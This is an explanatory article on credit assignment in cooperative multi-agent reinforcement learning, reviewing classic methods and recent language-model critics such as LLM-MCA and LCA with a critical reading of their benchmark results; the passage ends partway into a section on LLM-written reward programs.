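# Language-model critics that assign individual rewards in team reinforcement learning

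## Why is it hard to reward each member of a team?

Cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which several agents learn to do one task together by trial and error. An agent is any program that observes something and acts on it, such as a simulated warehouse robot, a unit in a strategy game, or a language model that writes database queries. After acting, an agent receives a number called the reward rather than a correct answer to copy, and training makes well-rewarded behaviour more common. In a team, the reward usually measures the joint result, and every member receives the same one. Because this shared reward causes problems, researchers have recently tried to replace it with a separate reward for each agent, by having a language model read what the team did and judge what each agent contributed.

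Each agent chooses its actions using a policy, a trainable rule (usually a neural network) that gives each available action a probability based on what the agent sees. A rollout is one complete recorded attempt at the task, and the team reward is the single score that the whole team receives for it. *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (Yang, Mallick and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three language models that answer questions about data. A planner proposes the steps, a database agent writes the queries, and an analyst interprets the results. An evaluator compares the final figure with the true one and awards 1 for an exact match or, say, 0.85 for a partly correct estimate, and all three models have to learn from that one score.

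Policy-gradient methods turn the number into learning. The simplest of them, REINFORCE, changes the parameters $\theta_i$ of agent $i$'s policy $\pi_i$ in the direction

$$g_i = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t (R - b)\,\nabla_{\theta_i} \log \pi_i(a_{i,t} \mid o_{i,t})\right],$$

where $o_{i,t}$ is what the agent saw at step $t$, $a_{i,t}$ is what it then did, and $R$ is the reward. The gradient term is the change in parameters that would make the action more likely. The factor in front, $R - b$, is the advantage: how much better things went than a reference level $b$, the baseline. A positive advantage makes the action more likely in future and a negative one makes it less likely.

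The baseline can be any quantity that does not depend on the agent's own action. Subtracting it does not change the average update. The probabilities of an agent's actions always add up to 1, so raising some lowers the others by the same total, and the baseline's contribution to the update averages to zero. A good baseline makes individual updates vary less around the average, so the agent needs fewer rollouts.

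Three update rules recur in the work on language-model critics, and each gets its baseline from a different source. PPO, introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), limits how far one update can move the policy. In practice, it takes its baseline from a value function, a second network that learns to predict future reward. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that GRPO drops this second network and has the model attempt the same prompt several times. Each attempt's advantage is its score minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. *REINFORCE++* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) normalises advantages over the whole training batch instead of one prompt's group. As they stand, all three rules compare an attempt with what attempts usually earn, without separating the contributions of individual team members.

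The credit assignment problem is working out how much each agent, or each action, contributed to the reward. In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Effective and Explainable Multi-Agent Credit Assignment*, Nagpal, Dong and colleagues (2025) separate structural credit (which agent?) from temporal credit (which moment in a long run of actions?). The formula above assigns neither, because it applies the same $R - b$ to every action of every agent. Temporal credit alone can be very hard to assign. In a survey of the field, *From Reasoning to Agentic*, Zhang (2026) cites a software-repair set-up in which an agent took about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per attempt. If the agent makes one wrong tool call at turn 3 and the attempt fails, dozens of correct later actions receive the same penalty.

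### Ten agents and one sum

When all agents receive the same team reward, most of the variation in an agent's reward can come from its teammates' choices. For example, if ten agents each independently contribute 0 or 1 with equal chance and all receive the sum $S$, each contribution has variance 0.25 and $S$ has variance 2.5. An agent's own choice therefore accounts for only a tenth of the variation in its reward.

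If one parameter sets the agent's probability of contributing on a logistic scale, the gradient term is the agent's action minus that probability, which is $+\tfrac12$ if it contributed and $-\tfrac12$ if it did not. With the average sum, 5, as the baseline, one rollout produces the update $(S-5)(a-\tfrac12)$. This update averages 0.25, so the agent learns to contribute in the long run, but its standard deviation is 0.75, three times the average. The update raises the probability of contributing in half of all rollouts, leaves it unchanged in a quarter, and wrongly lowers it in a quarter, as when the agent contributed but only three of its nine teammates did. Reducing the standard error to a tenth of the average update takes 900 rollouts.

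In this example, the baseline reduces the variance of the update from 6.8 to 0.56, but it can't reduce it further. If the agent's reward is instead its own contribution, with a baseline of ½, the update is exactly 0.25 every time, so one rollout is enough to determine it.

The noise grows with the team. Yang and Liu (2026), in *Descent-Guided Policy Gradient for Scalable Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, write the variance of one agent's gradient estimate as approximately

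$$\sigma^2_{\text{self}} + (N-1)\,\sigma^2_{\text{others}},$$

which is the agent's own exploration plus a helping of noise from each of its $N-1$ teammates. (In the ten-agent sum the first term happens to be zero and each teammate adds 1/16.) They measured the growth in a one-step game where agents share a congestion cost: the variance rose from 8.9 with 5 agents to about 5,700 with 1,500. Kuba, Wen and colleagues (2021), in *Settling the Variance of Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, had earlier proved an upper bound on the extra variance that rises linearly with the number of teammates.

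A shared reward can also affect how well agents learn. In a task where agents assign computing jobs to servers, Yang and Liu compared multi-agent PPO, trained on the shared reward, with their own method, which uses a queueing model of the system to give each agent a separate and much less noisy signal. With two agents, the methods performed about equally well. With ten, PPO scored −29.4 and their method scored −9.7 (closer to zero is better), even though PPO had trained for two and a half times as many episodes. The result is useful evidence of the problem, but the method is not a general solution because few tasks come with a queueing model.

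Adding agents can make learning harder even when the variance of the gradient estimate falls. *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (2017) gives another toy problem, in which $N$ agents each have two actions. As $N$ grows, the variance falls, but the chance that a sampled step points in the right direction shrinks exponentially.

A shared reward also goes to agents that do nothing. In the ten-agent sum, if its teammates behave as before, an agent that never contributes receives 4.5 on average, more than four fifths of the 5.5 it would receive by always contributing. The average update still favours contributing, but the agent has to contribute by chance to learn this. If it contributes only once in a hundred rollouts, the noise in a single update is about eighteen times the signal, so an agent that has become idle may stay idle for a long time.

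The problem is worse when a weak agent's attempts hurt the team. In *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017) call this the "lazy agent" problem and illustrate it with a two-player football team whose reward is the number of goals. Once one player becomes the better scorer, a shot by the other usually turns out worse for the team, so the weaker player learns not to shoot and never improves. When Sunehag and colleagues trained two agents as if they were a single agent, one did the work and the other stayed idle. Language-model teams have a milder version of this problem. A run can succeed even though one agent's messages were redundant, and the shared reward then reinforces those messages along with the useful ones.

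### The older remedies

Most remedies from before language models try to recover something like the agent's own contribution from the team's result. The most direct is the difference reward, which Wolpert and Tumer proposed in the early 2000s:

$$D_i = r(s, \mathbf{u}) - r(s, (\mathbf{u}_{-i}, c_i)).$$

Here $\mathbf{u}$ is the team's joint action in situation $s$, and the second term is the reward the team would have received if agent $i$ had taken a default action $c_i$ and its teammates had acted the same. In the ten-agent sum, with 0 as the default, the nine teammates' contributions cancel, so $D_i$ equals agent $i$'s own contribution. Any action by agent $i$ that raises $D_i$ also raises the team reward, because the subtracted term does not depend on agent $i$'s action.

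The second term is hard to obtain because it requires knowing what would have happened if the agent had taken a default action. Estimating this normally takes a simulator and one extra simulation per agent. Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, point out that this is not possible in the strategy game StarCraft or in the real world. The default action can also be hard to choose. If the default for the planner in a language-model team is an empty plan, the database agent might have nothing to do, and the planner would then earn credit for writing any plan at all. Language-model teams can nevertheless be rerun, and reruns matter more as teams grow. In *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026), the noise of a removal-based estimate for one role, relative to that of shared reward, was 0.41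 with three agents and 0.09 with nine.

Foerster and colleagues proposed COMA, short for counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients, to avoid the simulator. During training the method learns a function $Q(s, \mathbf{u})$ that predicts the team's return from the situation and everybody's actions. Agent $i$'s advantage is then

$$A_i = Q(s, \mathbf{u}) - \sum_{u'_i} \pi_i(u'_i \mid \tau_i)\, Q(s, (\mathbf{u}_{-i}, u'_i)),$$

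with $\tau_i$ standing for what the agent has seen and done so far. The sum is a baseline. It holds the teammates' actions fixed, runs through everything agent $i$ could have done instead, and averages the predictions by how likely the agent was to do each. No default action is necessary. In the ten-agent example $A_i$ comes to the agent's contribution minus ½, which is the noiseless signal found earlier. Papers on these methods call $Q$ a "critic"; from here on the word means a separate language model that judges each agent's contribution.

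In StarCraft battles with five marines a side, COMA's agents won 81% of the time, against 71% for a version with the same kind of learned $Q$ and an ordinary baseline. With three marines a side, the figures were 87% and 83%. COMA's main weakness is that $Q$ takes the whole team's actions as input. Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues (2018), in *QMIX*, judge that training it becomes impractical beyond a handful of agents. Researchers also disagree about how much noise COMA removes. Kuba and colleagues prove that its baseline removes the number of agents from their bound on the extra variance, while Yang and Liu maintain that the noise still grows with the team. The proof assumes an exact $Q$, so it is less reassuring for large teams, where the errors in a learned $Q$ would have to stay small even as its inputs multiply.

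Value decomposition takes another route, by learning the team's value as a combination of individual ones. In value-decomposition networks (VDN), the method of Sunehag and colleagues, the combination is a plain sum:

$$Q_{\text{tot}}(\boldsymbol{\tau}, \mathbf{u}) = \sum_i Q_i(\tau_i, u_i).$$

Each agent has a network for its own term, which depends only on what that agent sees and does. Training compares the sum with the team reward and passes the error back into all the networks at once. Afterwards each agent simply picks the action with the highest value in its own term. QMIX, from Rashid and colleagues, relaxes the sum. A further network mixes the individual values in a way that can depend on the situation, subject to one condition,

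$$\frac{\partial Q_{\text{tot}}}{\partial Q_i} \ge 0,$$

so that raising an agent's own value can never lower the team's.

Both forms restrict what the method can represent. Rashid and colleagues show the limits of the sum in a small game where one agent first chooses between two branches. The first branch gives a reward of 7 whatever the two agents do next. The second gives 8 if both then choose action B, 1 if only one does, and 0 if neither does. No sum of one term per agent fits the rewards 0, 1, 1 and 8. VDN estimated the value of the best outcome at 6.51, so agents that rely on this estimate choose the first branch and get 7. QMIX can represent these rewards, but it fails where an agent's best action depends on what a teammate does at the same moment, as when two robots must go through different doors.

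The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, is the most principled division and the most expensive. Let $v(S)$ be the score that a subset $S$ of the $n$ agents achieves without the others. Agent $i$ receives

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

The Shapley value of agent $i$ is the average change in the team's score when that agent joins, taken over all orders in which the agents could join one at a time. Suppose an empty team scores 0, a planner alone 0.2, a database agent alone 0.4, and both together 1. The planner adds 0.2 if it joins first and 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 if it joins second, so its Shapley value is 0.4. The database agent adds 0.4 or 0.8, so its value is 0.6. The two values sum to the team's score of 1. Crediting each agent with the drop in score when it alone is removed from the full team would instead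 give 0.6 and 0.8, which sum to 1.4.

Among the properties that single out the Shapley value are that the shares add up to the total, interchangeable agents receive equal shares, and an agent that never makes a difference receives nothing. A share can also be negative if the team does better without the agent. Calculating the shares requires a score for every possible subset of agents, and ten agents form 1,024 subsets. To score a team of language models with an agent removed, Yang and colleagues propose replaying the recorded conversation up to that agent's first turn and having the remaining agents write everything after it anew. Their proposal is theoretical and includes no experiments. At this stage, it also doesn't show which of an agent's messages deserve credit, because all of the agent's messages in a rollout share one value until a further step divides it among them.

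### The case for a language model

These methods are even harder to apply to teams of language models. A learned value function works best when similar situations and actions recur often, as in a game with a dozen possible moves. Yang and colleagues observe that language-model agents act in long texts that seldom repeat, and often get only a coarse score at the end. Reruns don't need a value function, but even the simple scheme that leaves each agent out once requires one additional evaluation per agent, according to Zhang's survey.

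Nagpal and colleagues observe that a person who looks through a record of the agents' behaviour often assigns credit better than existing algorithms do. For example, a person can see that one robot blocked a corridor without needing a thousand similar examples. Nagpal and colleagues therefore propose giving the job to a language model, which receives a description of the task in words together with the agents' observations, actions and rewards, and returns a number for each agent with an explanation.

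The result is a judged contribution, whereas a measured contribution comes from running the task again without the agent or with a substitute. Zhang classes such judgments as proxies until somebody has checked them against actual interventions, and proves that a written record alone may not be enough to tell even whether an action helped or hurt. For example, if a hidden coin determines what the agent does and every recorded attempt succeeds, the record is equally consistent with two explanations. The recorded action may have helped, because the opposite action would have made some of those attempts fail. Or the recorded action may be harmful on average, and the attempts succeeded only because of the circumstances in which the agent happened to take it.

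Only knowledge from outside the record can decide between such worlds, and a language model has a lot of it. For example, it has learned from its training text that a query against the wrong table ruins the analysis built on it, and that two robots can lift a load too heavy for one. A value function has to learn such things from the team's rewards, despite the noise described above. The critic can apply this knowledge to the first rollout it is given, which requires processing the rollout but not running the task again.

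## How does a critic turn its judgment into a reward for each agent?

A critic writes text, but an agent's learning rule needs numbers. Nagpal and colleagues take the simplest approach and ask the critic to write a number for each agent at each step of a rollout. In *Speaking the Language of Teamwork*, Lin and colleagues (2025) give the critic the easier task of picking the better of two situations for a given agent. A small network then learns a reward from many such choices.

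In both designs the agents are small neural networks that play simple cooperative games. The critic takes part only in training. Afterwards each agent acts alone, using what it can see.

### Scoring every step

Nagpal and colleagues call their method LLM-MCA (large language model multi-agent credit assignment). In Spaceworld, one of their test games, two satellites named Alice and Bob move around a 10-by-10 grid and carry two mirror segments to their goal cells. If both try to enter the same cell, the collision destroys them and the team reward is 0. Otherwise the team gets 10 points, minus one for every step beyond the minimum.

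The critic first receives a fixed prompt with four parts. The first gives the rules and aim of the game, including that collisions are fatal. The second explains the data: arrays of coordinates, a note of which satellite holds a segment, and a code number for each action. The third defines temporal and structural credit assignment and the two ways in which teamwork typically goes wrong. In under-collaboration, fewer agents attempt a subtask than it requires, and in over-collaboration more do. Nagpal and colleagues use the term "Agreement Problem" for the problem of getting the right number of agents to settle on the same plan, and the prompt illustrates it with an example from the game. The last part is an instruction to write one array of credits for Alice and one for Bob, with an entry for every time step and an explanation, and to try to keep the total below ten.

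The agents then play, and the training program appends a batch of their rollouts to this prompt, with every observation, action and team reward. Because the networks update in batches anyway, the program queries the critic once per batch instead of after every step. This takes fewer queries and lets the critic judge early moves in light of how the episode ended. A short parser then finds the arrays in the critic's answer and normalises the numbers. Nagpal and colleagues give no formula for the normalisation.

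The agents learn with double DQN, which works differently from the policy-gradient rules described earlier. Each agent has a network $Q_i$ that predicts how much reward each available action will eventually bring, and it mostly takes the action with the highest prediction. After each step $k$, training moves the prediction for the chosen action towards

$$c^i_k + \gamma\,\bar{Q}_i\bigl(o^i_{k+1}, \arg\max_a Q_i(o^i_{k+1}, a)\bigr).$$

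Here $c^i_k$ is the critic's credit for agent $i$, $o^i_{k+1}$ is what the agent sees next, $\bar{Q}_i$ is a copy of the network that is updated more slowly, and $\gamma$ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The team reward reaches the agents only through the critic, which reads it in the record, so it doesn't appear in the formula.

This changes what the team is training for. The original aim was to maximise the expected sum of team rewards, $\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_k R_k\right]$. LLM-MCA replaces it with a surrogate objective, the expected sum of the critic's credits:

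$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_k \sum_{i=1}^{N} c^i_k\right].$$

The two aims coincide if the credits at every step add up to the team reward, but nothing in LLM-MCA enforces this. Kapoor, Tessera and colleagues (2025) argue in *Redistributing Rewards Across Time and Agents for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that a credit assignment method has to leave the best policy of the original task unchanged. They object even to methods that train a model to make the individual rewards sum to the team reward, because the guarantee then depends on how well the model fits.

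The training also differs from the objective in a second way, because the objective adds up all the agents' credits, but each agent learns only from its own. If Alice steps aside so that Bob can pass, her move raises Bob's later credits, but she learns to repeat it only if the critic includes some of that benefit in her array. A difference reward would include it automatically, since it compares the team's results with and without the agent's action, but here it depends on the critic's judgment.

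Nagpal and colleagues print one of the critic's answers, for a game in which Alice and Bob pick apples. Over nine time steps, Alice receives the credits 3, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 5 and Bob receives 2, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 5. The accompanying explanation is that Alice earns more because she "contributed slightly more in the later stages". In fact, their credits differ only at the first step. Nagpal and colleagues count the explanations as a major advantage over older methods, which assign credit with an opaque network, but in this example a person who read only the explanation would have the wrong idea of what the agents were about to learn.

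The same answer also barely distinguishes between the agents. Eight of the nine entries give them equal credit, and seven of those give each agent 1 for a step in which nothing notable seems to have happened. Flat credit like this could do harm in Spaceworld, because each wasted step would lose the team one point but give each of the two satellites one credit. The normalisation may remove such constants, and the Spaceworld agents learned to finish in the minimum time, so the problem evidently didn't arise there.

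### Handing out tasks as well

Nagpal and colleagues inspected the critic's output and noticed that it often assumed a particular division of labour, such as one apple for Alice and another for Bob. If an agent had learned a different division, its credit dropped sharply. The agents could not see this plan, and their training became unstable.

In the variant LLM-TACA ("task and credit assignment"), the critic may make its plan explicit by writing a short array of integers for each agent along with the credits. The array could be the coordinates of the apple the agent should go for, and the agent's network receives it as an extra input. The agents have no critic after training, so the training program gradually phases out this input by replacing more and more of the task inputs with zeros and switching off the neurons attached to them at an increasing rate.

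LLM-TACA assigns credit, but for much of training it also gives each agent instructions about where to go. None of the comparison systems receive such instructions.

### A large margin over a weak opponent

The critic in all the experiments was Gemma-7B, a small open model from 2024. Nagpal and colleagues trained each system five times on each task. Their main baseline was MAPPO, a multi-agent form of PPO whose value function takes the whole team's situation as input and is trained on the shared reward.

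Most of the tasks come from *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks* (Papoudakis, Schäfer and colleagues, 2020), which tested nine conventional methods on them, also with five runs each. In the foraging tasks, agents with different skill levels collect food, and some items require several agents at once. A score of 1 means they collected everything. In the warehouse tasks, robots that see only the 3-by-3 square around them fetch requested shelves, and the team earns 1 point per delivery. The table compares the new results with the older ones.

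| Task | LLM-MCA | LLM-TACA | MAPPO, same experiments | MAPPO, 2020 benchmark | Independent Q-learning, 2020 benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climbing game | 195 | 210 | 175 | 175 | 195 |
| Spaceworld | 10.0 | 10.0 | 6.0 | – | – |
| Foraging, mean of 7 tasks | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.67 |
| Warehouse, tiny, 4 robots | 16.44 | 33.65 | 2.05 | 49.42 | 0.72 |
| Warehouse, small, 4 robots | 13.47 | 21.59 | 2.01 | 27.00 | 0.14 |
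| Warehouse, tiny, 2 robots | 10.12 | 17.13 | 1.43 | 21.16 | 0.28 |
| Warehouse, mean | 13.34 | 24.12 | 1.83 | 32.53 | 0.38 |

In the new warehouse experiments, LLM-MCA scored 13.34, about seven times MAPPO's 1.83. But in the older benchmark, MAPPO averaged 32.5 on the same three tasks, well above the new scores of both versions of the critic.

The most likely reason for MAPPO's low warehouse scores in Nagpal and colleagues' runs is too little training. Papoudakis and colleagues trained MAPPO for 40 million time steps in the warehouse. *An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2025) uses the same figure, so that is an ordinary amount for this task. Nagpal and colleagues don't report how many steps they used. Their MAPPO scores in foraging agree closely with the older ones, so their implementation seems sound and the problem must be specific to the warehouse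 runs. Too little training would explain it, because a robot has to find a requested shelf, load it and carry it to the goal before the team earns its first point. Poorly chosen settings could also explain it.

The way the two studies summarise a run explains little of the gap. Papoudakis and colleagues report the best point reached in training, which raises every method's score somewhat. But MAPPO's average over all of training, including the early period when it can do almost nothing, was 24.6, still slightly above LLM-TACA's 24.1. MAPPO also benefited from parameter sharing, in which all robots train one network. With a separate network for each robot, its best scores averaged 23.3, about level with LLM-TACA and well ahead of LLM-MCA.

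So the sevenfold margin doesn't show that a critic gets robots to a level that ordinary training can't reach. If the new experiments gave every system the same short budget, the margin means that the critic's agents learned much sooner, which would still be valuable wherever rollouts take a lot of time or compute. Establishing that would require the number of steps and a curve of scores against steps.

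A longer run would also be hard to judge in this way. In the default settings, a warehouse episode lasts 500 steps and each robot observes 71 numbers per step, so one episode with four robots contains 142,000 numbers. Gemma-7B accepts only about 8,000 tokens at once, so it must judge short stretches of an episode or a condensed version. Four robots would also need 160 million credits over 40 million steps. Nagpal and colleagues list the critic's slowness as a limitation of the method.

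Independent Q-learning, in the last column of the table, is a fairer comparison for LLM-MCA. It trains each agent on the shared reward and treats the agent's teammates as part of the environment. In these runs, too, the agents shared one network. This setup is close to LLM-MCA without the critic. In the warehouse, independent Q-learning learned almost nothing in its 4 million steps, while LLM-MCA's agents delivered shelves regularly. The training budgets and many other details may differ, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the critic's rewards contain information that a Q-learning agent can use and the team reward lacks.

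The results are less favorable to LLM-MCA in the climbing game, where two agents each choose among three actions for 25 rounds. One pair of actions earns the team 11 per round and another earns 7, but the team loses 30 if one agent plays its part of the first pair while the other plays its part of the second. Most learners settle for the safe 7 and finish with 175 instead of the possible 275. LLM-MCA averaged 195, the same as independent Q-learning without a critic. That average would result if one run in five found the better pair. LLM-TACA, with explicit tasks, reached 210.

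The critic does best in Spaceworld, where both versions scored a perfect 10 in all five runs. MAPPO averaged 6.0 and QMIX 4.4, because some runs succeeded and others failed completely. Nagpal and colleagues designed this game, so there are no outside scores to check the comparison systems' results against.

### Ranking instead of scoring

Scores that a language model writes directly as numbers have no fixed scale. A credit of 5 in one batch may stand for the same quality of play as a 3 in the next, so the agents can't distinguish a change in their behaviour from a shift in the critic's scale. People have the same difficulty with marks out of ten, and find it easier to say which of two essays is better. Lin and colleagues' method, LCA ("LLM-guided credit assignment"), builds on this.

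The critic receives a description of the task and the team's goal, along with two situations from the game, and judges which situation is better. It does this separately for each agent, using a prompt that labels that agent "ego" and the others "teammate". The labels matter because the answer can depend on which agent the critic is judging. Suppose two robots must lift a heavy load together. In situation A, the first robot is at the load and the second is far away. In situation B, they have swapped places. The two situations are equally good for the team, but the critic should prefer A when the first robot is "ego", because that robot has done its part, and B when the second robot is "ego".

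The prompt also includes an instruction to assume that the teammates act well. Without this assumption, the value of standing at the load would depend on whether the partner was likely to come too. Early in training the partner moves more or less at random and probably won't come, so a critic that took this into account could give the first robot little reward for going to the load. The same would apply to the second robot, and each would be right to stay away as long as the other did. The assumption prevents this and also keeps a teammate's mistakes from affecting the agent's own reward.

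However, if the partner has learned some other useful habit and never comes to the load, the critic keeps rewarding the robot that waits there. An agent then learns to work well with ideal teammates, which may behave differently from the ones it has.

A small network next turns the rankings into scores. For agent $i$ it assigns a score $\sigma_i(s)$ to each situation $s$, and the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to infer strengths from pairwise contests, links the scores to the critic's answers:

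$$P(s \text{ beats } s') = \frac{e^{\sigma_i(s)}}{e^{\sigma_i(s)} + e^{\sigma_i(s')}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\sigma_i(s) - \sigma_i(s'))}}.$$

Training minimises the loss

$$L = -\sum_{(s,\,s')} \log P(s \text{ beats } s'),$$

where the sum runs over all the ranked pairs and $s$ is always the situation that the critic preferred. If the critic prefers $s$ to $s'$ in nine out of ten queries, the best-fitting scores differ by $\ln 9 \approx 2.2$. If it does so in six out of ten, they differ by only 0.4, and if its answers are a coin toss, they don't differ at all.

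The agent's reward for a step is the change in its score:

$$r^i_k = \sigma_i(s_{k+1}) - \sigma_i(s_k).$$

An agent earns a positive reward for a move that improves its situation and a negative reward for one that worsens it. When the critic's rankings are inconsistent, the scores are nearly equal and the reward is close to zero, which reduces the effect of random ranking errors. The method doesn't reduce the effect of errors the critic makes every time, because consistent rankings produce a large gap between scores even when they are wrong.

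The learned network also reduces calls to the language model, because it can score new situations by itself once it has fitted the rankings. The number of calls then depends on how many pairs the network needs, not on how long the agents train. Having the language model write its credit rule as a program requires even fewer calls.

Lin and colleagues report that agents trained with LCA learned faster and reached higher returns than agents trained with leading conventional methods. The faster learning may partly explain the higher returns, because agents that learn sooner score higher until the others catch up. The difference in returns may therefore depend partly on when training stops, as it may have in the warehouse.

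Hand-designed individual rewards would be a more demanding comparison than a method that learns from the team reward, because they can be as frequent and as specific to each agent as the critic's rewards. They are also the practical alternative to a critic, since Lin and colleagues want to spare people the work of designing such rewards, which they describe as complex and labour-intensive.

### Can the agents end up with the wrong goal?

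The reward in LCA resembles a much older technique, potential-based shaping. Shaping means adding an extra reward to guide learning, and the usual danger is that the agent learns to collect the extra reward instead of doing the task. For example, if a designer rewards a delivery robot for every step toward the goal but doesn't penalize steps away from it, the robot can keep collecting reward by walking back and forth.

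A theorem that *Agent-Temporal Credit Assignment for Optimal Policy Preservation in Sparse Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) traces to Ng (1999) rules this out for extra rewards of a particular form. Choose any function $\Phi$ of the situation, called the potential, and add to the ordinary reward at each step

$$F(s_k, s_{k+1}) = \gamma\,\Phi(s_{k+1}) - \Phi(s_k).$$

Over an episode the discounted extra rewards come to

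$$\sum_{k \ge 0} \gamma^k \bigl[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{k+1}) - \Phi(s_k)\bigr] = -\Phi(s_0).$$

Each potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so everything cancels except the first term. In an episode that ends, this requires the potential of the final state to be zero. Because the agent cannot change the situation it starts from, the shaping shifts the return of every policy by the same amount, and whichever policy was best before is still best.

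The theorem holds for every potential, even a bad one. A bad potential can misdirect the agent for a long time and slow its learning, but it can't make a bad policy optimal. This property is attractive when the reward comes from a language model. Unlike the guarantee that Kapoor and colleagues criticise, this one doesn't depend on how accurate a learned model is.

With several agents the guarantee is weaker. Two 2011 papers, one by Lu and colleagues and one by Devlin and Kudenko, extended the result to teams in which each agent has its own potential. Shaping does not change any agent's best response to what its teammates do, so it also preserves the game's stable outcomes, in which no agent gains by changing its behaviour alone. But a game can have several stable outcomes, and the theorem does not determine which one the agents will reach. In the climbing game, the action pairs with rewards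 of 7 and 11 are both stable, and shaping may push the agents towards either.

LCA satisfies these conditions only in part. Its reward is a plain difference of scores, with no $\gamma$ in front of the first term, and that small omission changes the sum. Suppose that $\gamma$ is 0.99 and that a robot moves from a cell with score 0 to a cell with score 1. Under exact shaping it earns 0.99 for the move and then pays 0.01 for every step it stays, and in the long run the payments cancel the gain. Under the plain difference it earns 1 for the move and pays nothing to stay. In general, over a long run, the plain differences add up to

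$$-\sigma_i(s_0) + (1-\gamma)\sum_{k \ge 1} \gamma^{k-1} \sigma_i(s_k),$$

which is a constant plus a weighted average of the scores of all the situations the agent passes through. The agent gains by getting into situations that the critic likes and staying in them. Without discounting, the differences would add up to the last score minus the first, and the agent would gain by finishing in a situation that the critic likes. If the critic's preferences are sound this is harmless, but the guarantee against a mistaken critic is gone.

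The theorem also assumes that shaping is added to the team reward, so its guarantee doesn't apply if the learned reward replaces the team reward. An agent with exact shaping as its only reward would have nothing to learn, because every policy would earn the same return.

LCA's difference of scores is safer than LLM-MCA's direct score. Under LCA, a robot that moves into a favoured cell and out again earns 1 and then loses 1, so it gains almost nothing by going in circles. Under LLM-MCA, the critic may reward both moves or only the first, so the robot can collect more reward each time it repeats them. However, a difference of scores gives the same reward to two actions that lead to the same situation. In the climbing game, the agents see the same thing in every round whatever they do, so a score that depends only on what they see would be constant, and they couldn't learn from it which actions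 are better.

### What is doing the work?

Both methods are meant to improve credit assignment, but their critics change three things at once. They divide the reward among the agents, give feedback at every step instead of one number after a completed delivery, and add knowledge about the task, some from the prompt and some from the language model's training. Any of these changes could speed up learning, but only dividing the reward among the agents addresses the problem of a shared reward.

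Nagpal and colleagues acknowledge the other two. They write that early in training the critic mainly invents subgoals and rewards the agents for reaching them, and that its knowledge of the goal gives it an immediate advantage over methods that cannot use such knowledge. In Spaceworld, for example, the critic's prompt includes the fact that collisions are fatal, while agents trained with MAPPO have to learn this by crashing.

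Language models can produce large gains in this way even without a team. *Towards Efficient Multi-Agent and Temporal Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, 2025) describes RICOL, in which a language model reviews a single agent's past actions and turns a rare reward into frequent feedback. RICOL greatly outperformed PPO on BabyAI, a set of small grid worlds with written instructions. Because a single agent has no teammates to share credit with, the whole gain came from denser feedback and the language model's knowledge. Chen's experiments used different games and a different kind of agent from LLM-MCA's, so they don't show what fraction of LLM-MCA's gain has the same source.

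The older benchmark offers a more direct clue because it includes methods that don't divide credit. One of these, independent PPO, trains on the shared reward with a value function that uses only a single robot's observations. When all the robots trained one common network, it averaged 23.9 in the warehouse after 40 million steps, far above LLM-MCA and level with LLM-TACA. With a separate network for each robot, it averaged only 9.5, below both. In foraging, a simpler independent method, IA2C, averaged 0.96 against LLM-MCA's 0.93. With at most four agents, a shared reward is evidently not a great obstacle if training lasts long enough and the agents pool their experience in one network. Papoudakis and colleagues list the rarity of rewards as the warehouse's main difficulty, and they suggest that VDN and QMIX fail there because these methods need fairly frequent rewards to learn how much each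 agent contributed.

Results for different team sizes also suggest, though only weakly, that the critic doesn't help mainly by separating each robot's work from that of its teammates. If it did, its lead over MAPPO should widen considerably as teammates are added. In the tiny warehouse, LLM-MCA scored 7.1 times as much as MAPPO with two robots and 8.0 times as much with four, a small increase. The weak MAPPO runs also make both ratios unreliable.

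The difference between the two versions of the critic is more informative, since they share the same language model and the same type of agent. Adding explicit tasks raised the warehouse average from 13.34 to 24.12. This 81 per cent gain came from task knowledge, because the agents were told where to go. The comparison doesn't explain how LLM-MCA reached 13.34 without explicit tasks.

A few easy experiments could separate the effect of dividing credit among the agents from the effect of giving it at every step. To test the division, one could average the critic's credits over the agents at each step and give every agent the average. The feedback would be as frequent and well informed as before but no longer individual, so any loss in performance would measure the value of dividing the credit. To test the frequency, one could add up each agent's credits and give it the sum at the end of the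 episode. Randomly swapping credits between Alice and Bob would be harsher than averaging, because it also adds noise.

Nagpal and colleagues ran none of these controls. In the one answer they print, averaging the credits over the team would change Alice's first credit from 3 to 2.5 and Bob's from 2 to 2.5, leaving the other sixteen numbers unchanged. On the evidence so far, most of LLM-MCA's gain probably comes from frequent feedback by a critic with prior knowledge of how the game works. LCA's rankings are better suited to separating the agents, since the critic has to assess each one in turn. Averaging LCA's learned rewards over the team would show how much that separation helps.

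## Can the language model write the credit rule once instead of judging every attempt?

In a simple game, most of a critic's judgments apply the same few ideas, for example that carrying a requested shelf towards the goal is good. A language model can write these ideas once as a short program, which can then compute credit in every rollout without another call to the model. The model writes the program from a description of the task and does not need to read any rollouts.

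### Choosing the factors and learning their weights

In *Latent Reward* (Qu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), the language model writes half of the rule, and the other half is learned from the team's results. The method, LaRe, is for tasks where the only reward comes at the end of an episode. The language model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, receives a description of the task and an explanation of each number in an agent's observation, then writes a Python function that turns the observation and action into five or six factors. In a game where agents have to spread out over a set of landmarks, one factor might be the distance to the nearest landmark.

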